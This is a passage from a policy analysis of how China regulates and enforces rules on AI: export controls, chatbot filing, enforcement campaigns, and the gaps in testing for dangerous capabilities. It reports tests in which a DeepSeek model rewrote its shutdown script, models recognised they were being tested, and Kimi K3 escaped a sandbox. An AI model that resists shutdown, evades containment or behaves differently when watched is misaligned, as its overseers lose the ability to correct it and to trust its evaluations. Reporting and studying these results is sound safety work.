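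**Military and state projects.** The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A ministry that runs a model for its own staff does not have to file, because it is not serving the public. The ethics rules do cover research institutes under central government bodies, but these institutes submit their applications for the second review to the ministry responsible for them.

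A less obvious gap is that a Chinese company offering its best model only to customers abroad would not have to file under the Interim Measures, because they protect the public in China. Most large Chinese developers also want domestic users, so they file anyway.

### The export controls of October 2026

Until October 2026 the state had hardly regulated the movement of AI models across the border. On 16 October China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public could comment until 15 November.

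The proposed export bans cover technology for generating malicious code with AI, large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Xinhua and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities and for some large models and chip designs.

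What a company would need depends on how the model travels:

| How a listed model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| As open weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-weight release | Licence, granted almost automatically |
| On the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, granted almost automatically |
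| On a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The draft is strictest about private deals, where a foreign customer gets a copy that others do not, and lenient about open release. This makes sense as industrial policy, because open models win Chinese companies users abroad and the ministry says it wants to encourage open source, but it makes much less sense as protection against misuse. The commerce ministry's spokesperson cited the danger of malicious code in the hands of hostile groups as a main reason for the controls, and those groups can download open weights.

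The reach of the ban on malicious-code technology depends on how officials read it. If it covers only tools built for malicious code, it leaves out every general-purpose model. If it covers any model that can write good malware, it could stop the open release of most future frontier models from China. The lenient treatment of open source points strongly to the narrow reading. So does the case of Moonshot, a Chinese developer that removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

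One part of the announcement already applies. From 16 October until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of them. They must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the price. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, and calls this an approval. However, the announcement only requires companies to provide information and gives officials no grounds for refusing.

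Registration could still be useful for safety because it gives the state a record of which models are going abroad and to whom, and licensing would let it refuse exports. The concession for open weights is only a policy on how to grant licences, which the ministry could tighten without new legislation. But the licence decision would be its last chance to stop a release, because the controls don't apply to technology that is already public.

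Fines are also poorly suited to companies that give away their model weights. The State Council's regulation on technology trade bases fines for unlicensed exports on illegal income, and these companies have hardly any. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges in serious cases, which is a stronger threat.

An AI Safety in China headline described the controls as "not the end of open weight". Jamestown's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, written two months before the draft, predicted stricter treatment for riskier models. The draft has tiers, but they depend mostly on the sensitivity of the data, the customer and the technology, and it includes no test of how dangerous a model is.

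### Laws and plans in preparation

An AI law could close these gaps. In both 2023 and 2024, the State Council planned to send a draft to the legislature. In 2025, its plan mentioned only legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, and the legislature's plan listed AI legislation among projects that still needed study.

Scholars have drafted AI laws of their own. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law wrote the first two, each about 30 pages. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University Law School published a 13-page draft "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. It would ban some uses, including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and put duties on developers as well as providers. Its high-risk category includes systems that can spread across borders or mobilise people on a scale that threatens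 society. That could cover a frontier model, but the draft classifies AI mostly by use, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.

None of the drafts is official. Two articles in state media in the same month opposed a single AI law, arguing that conditions are not yet right and that a statute would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Experts were still publishing new drafts in October.

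The Party leadership and the State Council added AI safety incidents to the national emergency plan when they revised it in February 2025. The plan sets out which officials respond after an incident, but it has no rules for what developers must do beforehand.

A more promising proposal is for China to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result would trigger extra safeguards, and when it would stop. California already requires large developers to publish one. In China, 17 companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and the *Science* article urges developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems. Requiring a policy would suit a regulator that cannot yet test models well, because the regulator could punish a company for breaking its own promises. But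 a company could write a weak policy and keep to it, so officials would need to at least set minimum contents.

The force of such a duty would depend on its legal form. A departmental measure from the CAC would be subject to the limits on the fines and new duties that ministries can impose. A State Council regulation could carry serious fines and would not need a vote in the legislature. The State Council can also act quickly, as in 2016, when it rewrote its vaccine regulation within weeks of the Shandong scandal.

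## How have China's AI rules been enforced so far?

The CAC enforces its AI rules mainly by checking public chatbots through a filing process before launch and by running national campaigns against products and content that break the rules afterwards. It also punishes individual companies, but it usually leaves their names out of its lists of cases.

China keeps two registers of AI systems. The older one lists algorithms and began in 2022 with recommendation systems. Operators report these systems within ten working days after launch, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, so registration is not a condition of launching them. The newer register lists generative AI services, and a public chatbot must be on it before launch.

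Even the older register now consists mostly of generative AI. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. About 67% were generative services for the public, and another 20% were generative technology supplied to other businesses.

### How a chatbot gets its filing number

Pi and colleagues reconstructed the process from official documents. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* adds details from people who are paid to help with it.

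1. **Documents.** The company hands in its business and website licences, a letter of commitment, and identity papers for its legal representative and the employee responsible for the algorithm. For a large model it adds its service agreement, its rules for annotating training data, its list of blocked words and its test questions.
2. **Self-assessment.** The company tests its own model and writes a safety report of 100 pages or more. The list of blocked words must have at least 10,000 entries. The bank of test questions reportedly runs to between 20,000 and 70,000, far more than the 2,000 that TC260's 2024 document asked for.
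3. **Local review.** The CAC office in the company's home province consults with the company and tests the model, often over several rounds. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage.
4. **Central review.** The national CAC completes the filing. The whole review usually takes two to five months, and a company that fails may need up to a year to launch.
5. **Publication.** The CAC publishes the new filings in batches, every two months during 2026. The company must display the model's name and filing number in its product, and report any change to the filed information within ten working days.

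The public can see the company's name and the service's purpose, but not the safety report. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed can instead register with the local CAC office, which is easier.

China's register of generative AI services had 302 entries at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) and 748 a year later (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026 it had 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 apps (国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

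The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, or about three every working day. The drug regulator handled 38 applications a working day in 2004, when it was approving almost anything. The CAC's workload gives no reason to suspect rubber-stamping, but its notices don't give the number of reviewers, and they leave out refusals, so outsiders can't work out a pass rate.

The work is also unevenly spread. Beijing had over 200 filed models in January 2026, 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Offices in provinces with few AI companies get much less practice. Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) reports that provincial offices differ in how rigorously they assess services.

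### Buying a safety report

Companies can buy help with filing on the e-commerce site Taobao. A ChinaTalk writer posing as a student start-up received quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about US$2,000 to 11,000). One seller offered to write all the paperwork in 15 working days while the customer worked on the model, with a full refund if the CAC refused the filing. Specialist firms such as RealAI also help with filing and offer more serious testing of models.

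So the safety report that officials read may come from somebody who has never worked on the model. Similarly, drug companies filled in their own forms for factory certificates in 2003 and 2004, and inspectors mostly believed them. Filing has a better safeguard because the local office also tests the model. It is much easier to catch a chatbot saying something forbidden about Tiananmen than to spot a forged production record.

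Local governments also have an interest in filings. Many cities tie grants, computing subsidies or research funding to them, and Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, more than 12 times the highest quote on Taobao. Provinces once had similar reasons to approve their own drug factories. The national CAC controls the last step, which should limit the damage as long as it re-examines the model instead of just accepting the local office's verdict.

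### What the gate checks

Filing mostly tests whether a chatbot will produce content that the state has banned. ChinaTalk found that the CAC rarely emphasises the risks that models will help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or pursue goals of their own. Regulators have reacted little to Chinese developers' weak results on tests for these risks.

The pre-launch check on content seems to work fairly well with large developers. DeepSeek's first entry in the algorithm register dates from June 2024, seven months before the launch that made the company famous. But Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify the detailed technical material companies submit. A local CAC office can question a chatbot and see its answers, but it has to trust the company about the training data. The laboratory that tested Changsheng's vaccine was in much the same position.

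### Two years of campaigns

The CAC ran campaigns against the misuse of AI in 2025 and 2026, both part of a series called Qinglang ("clear and bright"). Oxford China Policy Lab reports that one campaign, apparently the 2025 one, removed 960,000 items in two months.

The 2026 campaign began in April and had two stages, which the CAC described in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

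| | Stage 1, reported 6 July | Stage 2, reported 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak safety filters, poisoned training data, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
| Items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts punished | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
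| Open-source datasets removed | 9 | None reported |

The September figures must cover only the second stage, because their totals for items and products are lower than those reported in July. So the whole campaign removed about 11.6 million items and dealt with about 75,000 accounts, unless officials counted some of them twice.

Almost all of this enforcement concerned content. In September the CAC also described seven types of violation, with examples. Six involved social media accounts, such as those that used AI to rewrite classic novels or put celebrities' faces on vulgar videos. The seventh involved websites whose AI characters produced sexual material.

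The campaign addressed model security only in its first stage, and only the nine datasets seem clearly related to it. The CAC also praised MiniMax for blocking people who tried to write viruses and phishing software with its models, and DeepSeek for adding checks for malicious samples in its training data. So officials care about some kinds of dangerous use, but the campaign's published results include no action against a company whose model made such use possible.

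The 14,000 products in the first stage show that many had bypassed the filing requirement or broken rules after filing. At the end of June, only 1,586 services and apps were on the CAC's generative AI lists, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 14,000 include AI characters that may not need their own filing and products that broke other rules.

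The campaign may also have sent companies to the register:

| | New filings per month | New registrations per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37 | 28 |
| January to April 2026 | 30 | 24 |
| May and June 2026 | 60 | 34 |
| July and August 2026 | 62 | 67 |
| September and October 2026 | 67 | 112 |

These are averages from the CAC's totals, including those for August in 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The rise in registrations fits the timing of the campaign well. Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store during the campaign, which gave developers of unregistered apps a good reason to register quickly. The rise in filings fits less well, because reviews take two to five months and most of the companies that finished in May and June had applied before the campaign began.

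### Are AI images and videos actually labelled?

Compliance with the labelling rules is unusually easy for outsiders to check, because anyone can open an app and look. In February 2026, a ChinaTalk researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote (Xiaohongshu), a large social media platform. In early June, during the first stage of the new campaign, Zilan Qian of Oxford China Policy Lab still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on both Rednote and WeChat's video channels.

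Neither check used a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of AI videos carry a label. But violations were easy to find nine months after the rules took effect, which reflects quite badly on enforcement of such a visible requirement.

Developers mostly comply. Chinese AI services label their output, though some charge for unlabelled versions, which the rules let them give to users who ask. Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video generator, gives paying customers files without the visible mark. Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance offers abroad, omits the mark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

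Labels can be lost after they are applied. A screenshot or a change of file format can strip the hidden label from an image's metadata, and sellers on Taobao offer to remove the visible one. Platforms then have to rely on detection software. According to Oxford China Policy Lab, commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images scored only 55% on real photographs with AI edits. Detectors also mistake human work for AI, and some Chinese artists now livestream their drawing to prove the work is their own.

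How hard platforms work to enforce the AI rules depends on their business. Rednote, which receives over 9 million posts a day, handled more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, most of them involving AI-run accounts. It went further than the rules required because its appeal depends on users believing that they are talking to other people. A platform that earns its money from traffic has less reason to check closely.

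China has no binding standard for how much unlabelled AI content a platform must catch. Drug regulators can define what counts as a passing sample, but the CAC has no similar way to decide whether a platform that detects half of its AI videos passes.

### Small penalties, no names

On 15 September 2026 the CAC published ten typical enforcement cases, two of which involved AI. A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program (a small app inside WeChat) that offered AI chat and images without visible or hidden labels, and without the required safety assessment. The CAC had the mini-program taken offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several large models, also without a safety assessment. The company received a warning and an order to correct the breach and discipline the people responsible.

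Neither company paid a fine. The other eight cases concerned cybersecurity and personal data, and six of them ended in fines. Those violations fall under statutes that allow substantial fines, while the AI rules are mostly departmental measures. Eight cases are too few to prove that the legal basis explains the different outcomes, and the AI violations may have been less serious.

The CAC named none of the ten companies and gave no penalty amounts. It also masked the names of most accounts and apps in its campaign reports. Drug regulators named Changsheng and Hualian, so competitors could see who had been punished, for what and how heavily. An AI company reading the CAC's September list can see that a company in Jiangsu was punished, but not which one.

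Fines under the companion rules would be tiny for a large developer. These rules are also a departmental measure, so fines set on their authority alone can't exceed 200,000 yuan (about US$28,000). China's larger internet companies together took in 874.9 billion yuan from January to May 2026 and made a profit of 79.9 billion, according to *2026年1—5月份互联网和相关服务业运行情况* (2026), a bulletin from MIIT's monitoring bureau (运行监测协调局). A company with 1% of that business would take in 200,000 yuan in five minutes and make that much profit in under an hour. Even the Cybersecurity Law's top fine of 10 million yuan would equal about four hours of its revenue.

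Suspending a service hurts a company much more than fining it. If the same company made a tenth of its revenue from a chatbot, each day offline would cost it 5.8 million yuan, 29 times the top fine under the companion rules. Users would also start to move to a competitor.

App stores can impose the same loss without a court or an inspector. Under the companion rules, they must check that an app has its safety assessment and filing, and they can refuse, suspend or remove one that breaks the rules. This leaves much of the enforcement to a few companies that the CAC already watches, such as Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo. Public hospital purchasing played a similar role with old generics. App stores are less useful against websites like the two in Jiangsu, which can reach users without them.

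### 15 July 2026

The CAC published the companion rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Companies had about three months to decide how to respond, and regulators had not yet penalised anyone under the rules. The large platforms' response around 15 July is the closest thing to a natural experiment on Chinese AI enforcement.

Tencent removed Yuanbao's AI characters on 30 June. On 4 July, ByteDance and Alibaba told users they would do the same with Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, according to 甄 (2026), *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行*, in Southern Metropolis Daily. Users had built many of these characters themselves. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) notes that the characters were chatbots for role-play, language practice and writing, not the newer agents that shop or book travel.

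On the day, a Beijing News reporter could still open the characters on both apps in the afternoon, though Doubao no longer let users create new ones. By the evening, Doubao's whole section for them was gone.

Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, blamed the cost of compliance and uncertainty about what the rules cover. The rules apply to continuous emotional interaction, but it is unclear exactly where that begins. He told reporters that companies would rather suspend everything than risk a breach (宋 and 温, 2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*). Private one-to-one chats are also very hard for platforms and regulators to police.

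Doubao gave only a product adjustment as the reason. But three competitors are unlikely to have dropped the same feature within about two weeks, two of them on the day the rules began, for purely commercial reasons. Commercial reasons may also have played a part, since Doubao had introduced paid features for office work in late June, and the companies may not have minded losing the characters, which were an older product.

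Three of China's largest technology companies withdrew a product because of a rule that carried only a trivial fine, before anyone was punished. They were probably worried about the risk to their filings and their relations with the CAC. A low number of penalties may not mean weak enforcement, because officials have nothing to punish when companies withdraw early.

The platforms removed more than the rules required. The rules exempt customer service, work assistants and teaching tools, but the platforms removed the characters that did those jobs along with the rest. Here the companies made the cuts themselves, whereas in Linyi the government shut compliant factories, but the reason was much the same: stopping everything is easier than sorting good from bad.

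ByteDance also continued to offer AI characters. Doubao's notice directed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, where they could create new ones. Moving them to a dedicated app may improve safety, since that app can have its own age checks and assessment. By the end of October, one companion service had completed its filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, but others may be operating under filings they made before the rules existed.

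Smaller apps are harder to judge. Beijing News found 344 complaints about AI characters on a consumer website. In one, a self-described minor who had paid an app to unlock a virtual companion was angry that the app now restricted romantic roles and kept demanding changes to the character. If the complaint is genuine, this app was also changing its product, but it had sold a virtual companion to a child. The rules have banned virtual partners for minors only since July.

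### Correction

China's AI rules do best at getting harmful products withdrawn, which drug regulators often struggled to do. When the drug Xinfu killed patients in 2006, officials could not account for about 1.4 million bottles. By contrast, a company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers from every user in one evening, and the CAC can order it to do so.

Compliance is hard to sustain after a campaign. Someone who loses an account can open another, and unlabelled videos were still easy to find after repeated campaigns. Oxford China Policy Lab thinks regulators accept this and aim to keep violations within a tolerable range, using the next campaign as a reminder to comply. If AI campaigns work like the regular pollution inspections, a third campaign in 2027 would be a better sign that compliance will last than another record number of deleted posts.

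Detection remains the weakest step. It works best on public posts, where platforms scan everything and users can complain, and much less well in private chats or on websites nobody has reported. The two Jiangsu sites ran on other companies' models, so checking those models' filings would not have revealed the sites. Open-weight models make detection even harder, because their developers can't see who is running them.

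## Can Chinese regulators judge how dangerous a model is?

The CAC can question a chatbot to find out whether it will produce banned content. A rule on dangerous capabilities would demand much more of officials. They would have to get the model before its release and test whether it can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and whether it resists being shut down. They would also need a test score above which a developer may not release a model, and the power to block the release.

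Chinese regulators already have much of the access and power they need, but they lack tests for how dangerous a model is and a threshold for acting on the results. The filing review gives officials months to examine a public chatbot before it can launch. In the United States, the government asks developers of the most capable models for up to 30 days of access before release, and developers can refuse, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's filing review does not cover in-house models or open-weight releases.

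### Who can test, and who can stop a release

The CAC has the most power over releases, but it is so secretive that outsiders don't know how many of its staff could test a frontier model. The National Internet Emergency Response Center, a technical body that works under the CAC's guidance, led the drafting of the second AI Safety Governance Framework, according to GMT8 Press' *Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework 2.0 released*. Judging by its name, the centre probably knows more about cyberattacks than about biology.

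The Party's definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the CAC's tests (Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*). When the advocacy group Human Rights in China asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to assess Xi Jinping and to explain what happened on 4 June 1989, the model avoided answering (HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026*). This censorship is also evidence of capacity, since companies change their models where the CAC knows what it wants and can test for it.

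Officials have begun to write about the other dangers too. In guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at spotting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But this duty is hard to enforce without a test of whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

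The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of two MIIT bodies that test models or plan to, runs voluntary safety assessments, so a company with a dangerous model can choose not to register. CAICT scheduled the 2026 tests for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

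The other body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a safety benchmark. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). None of these is about weapons, hacking or loss of control. The benchmark will cover 31 risks, the same number as in TC260's 2024 document on chatbots, so it may largely reuse that list.

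TC260 writes standards but doesn't test models itself. It recently set up a working group on AI safety, and its 2025 framework introduced a scheme for grading AI risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). If China ever sets a binding threshold for dangerous capabilities, TC260 will probably draft it, since it also wrote the pass marks for tests on banned content.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city government supports, runs the strongest tests of any state-backed body in China. It and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning. No model crossed a red line in the laboratory's first round of tests, in 2025. The laboratory has since made the tests harder. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes 17 new scenarios for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack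 by itself. But the laboratory can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, but three of its members do: CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their tests resemble foreign ones, such as those that check whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues caution that the quality is sometimes unclear.

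| Body | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | None published; filing mostly checks content | Can block or suspend a public service |
| CAICT (under MIIT) | Some, for companies that register | Certificates only |
| MIIT's industrial security centre | Building a benchmark that doesn't name them | None known |
| TC260 | Writes standards, runs no tests | Indirect, through the standards used in filing |
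| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes, including autonomous cyberattack | None |
| CnAISDA | None of its own | None |

### The expertise-authority gap

In the table, the bodies that test for dangerous capabilities have no power over a model's release, and no body with that power has published such a test. Asia Society's analysts call this the expertise-authority gap. They list eight Chinese ministries and agencies with an interest in frontier AI, including the army and the state security ministry, and conclude that Beijing still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the technology's risks.

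They find the same gap in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other US agency. But it doesn't license models, and its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment since 2024, but it doesn't decide on releases either.

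The American gap is narrower in practice. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in the summer of 2026, at the US government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking ability. Beijing could surely get the same from a Chinese company by asking informally, and with less argument, but someone would first have to tell officials which model might be dangerous.

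A few Chinese experts already have links to officials. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a commentary for the CAC's website on keeping AI under human control, China Daily reported. The World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, has published a report proposing shared testing tools and emergency procedures for halting a model's deployment, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Both suggest interest at the CAC, but neither gives the experts any say over whether a model is released.

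Staffing may be a smaller obstacle for AI than it was for medicines, where the review office had to grow from about 70 people to 800. The nine leading Chinese AI companies released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026, about a dozen a month, and most of those can't have been near the frontier. A small team could test the rest, and the CAC could also hire laboratories that already know how to test models. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, so a rule would only have to make these compulsory for the strongest models.

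It is harder to know what the test results mean.

### What independent tests have found

Concordia AI runs what it calls China's first third-party platform for monitoring frontier AI risks. It tests Chinese and foreign models on standard benchmarks and gives each a risk index in four areas (cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control). *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of the first report, says the highest index rose in a year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The index seems to reflect safeguards as well as ability, because the GPT and Claude families scored consistently low despite being among the most capable.

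The results for 2026 are worse. In the first quarter, safeguards against misuse improved but safety on loss of control stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. By August, the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the most detailed results, though for a single model. It covers the same four areas plus harmful manipulation. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It also tested the model with and without guardrails, the filters that a company puts around a model on its own servers.

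- In hacking, the model can help a user find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA sequences.
- When a test threatened to shut it down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.
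- When testers adapted their attacks to get round its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails won back between 18 and 47 points.

DeepSeek's model was less capable than the best open-weight models in all five areas, and much safer than its predecessor. But anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the guardrails, so the results without them matter most for an open-weight release.

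The true rate could be higher or lower than 40%, because Concordia saw frequent signs that the model recognised it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might play along with an obviously staged scene. This problem affects AI testers everywhere, and it means a regulator can't treat a good score on loss of control as proof of safety. Vaccine testing doesn't have this problem, because a vaccine can't detect a test and respond differently.

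DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia agreed its fee in advance and did not let DeepSeek review or veto the findings. This is a better arrangement than buying a safety report on Taobao. However, Concordia had only API access, so it could question the model but could not retrain it, as an attacker with the weights could. The model's name suggests a version from 13 August, but Concordia published the results in late November, which would be over three months too late for a check before release.

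Foreign testers also find safety problems in Chinese models. The Straits Times reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the controls of a sandbox, a closed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese officials may well have learned about this from the British.

### What developers do unasked

Most Chinese models are released without public safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases and could match published safety results to a specific model in only 31 cases, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of the 31, the results were out by launch. The rate is probably higher for recent, powerful models, and companies may test privately. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the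 international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

Since the summer of 2026, three of the leading developers have done more. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It worked with vetted security partners and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), then released the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of hacking.

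Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Based on The Next Web's figures, this appears to have reduced the new model's improvement on a hacking test by about a sixth. This protection probably lasts longer than training a model to refuse, because an attacker who strips out the refusals still doesn't get the missing knowledge. But the remaining five-sixths of the improvement is a lot of hacking skill to put on the internet permanently.

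DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it requires tests without guardrails before any release of weights, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The policy sorts models into tiers, separately for each area of risk:

| Tier | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
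|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra risk analysis, strict safeguards, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond | As L2, and a recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, product and other teams.

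The policy is a big step for DeepSeek, which, as AI Frontiers noted, had stayed out of the second round of China's voluntary commitments. It may not be wholly voluntary, though, because developers are already expected to have such a committee under the ethics rules of April 2026. DeepSeek may also have written the policy partly with European regulators in mind, since it uses their term for the dangers of the most capable models, "systemic risk".

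Its main weakness is that the tiers compare a model with its rivals. A model in L3 today drops to L1 once somebody publishes a stronger one, although it is just as useful to an attacker as before. This makes sense for judging how much one more release adds to the existing danger, but if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Concordia's results would put V4 Pro 0813 in L1, where the committee doesn't have to approve the release, despite what the model did to the shutdown scripts.

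Staff of Z.ai and Concordia AI have also written general guidance for such releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should set stricter limits for open weights than for models on their own servers, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model after release. It leaves loss of control off its list of risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. The gap between 40% and 12% in Concordia's DeepSeek results, published the same month, looks like weak evidence that it does.

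### What officials could check

| What the company did | What anyone can check | What only the company can show |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 | The dates and the benchmark scores | What the security partners found, and what Z.ai fixed |
| Moonshot removed hacking material | The released model's score | The removed data, and the score without the removal |
| DeepSeek sorts models into tiers | How a model compares with its rivals | The safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

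Open weights make part of the job easier. Officials can test a downloadable model without a warrant, an unannounced visit or the company's cooperation. They can also retrain it to see how quickly its safeguards can be removed, which Concordia couldn't do through an API. Drug regulators never get such complete access to a product so easily.

But by then it is too late to stop the release. Officials would need the weights some time before the public gets them, and the right to see the internal records in the last column. Changsheng's case suggests they should also rerun some of a developer's tests instead of relying on its paperwork. Z.ai has shown that a developer can tolerate a two-week wait, and a regulator with its tests ready could do a lot in that time.

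## How well does the medical comparison fit advanced AI?

China's drug regulator needed about two decades to become good at reviewing products, and its factory inspections are still patchy. This record is only a guide to AI if the same things decide success in both fields. Five conditions explain most of what went right and wrong with medicines:

1. Inspectors can see a breach. State laboratories caught a weak vaccine in 2017, but not the forged records behind another one.
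2. The product has to pass a gate before anyone can use it.
3. The central government holds the sanction. Provinces were slow to punish their own factories.
4. The public can see the harm and trace it to a product. Most of the big corrections followed deaths or media reports.
5. Enforcement fits the leadership's economic aims. The review office got its 700 extra staff when slow approvals were holding back Chinese drug companies.

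The table scores each condition from 0 (missing) to 3 (fully met). The AI scores concern rules on dangerous capabilities, such as hacking.

| Condition | Medicines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
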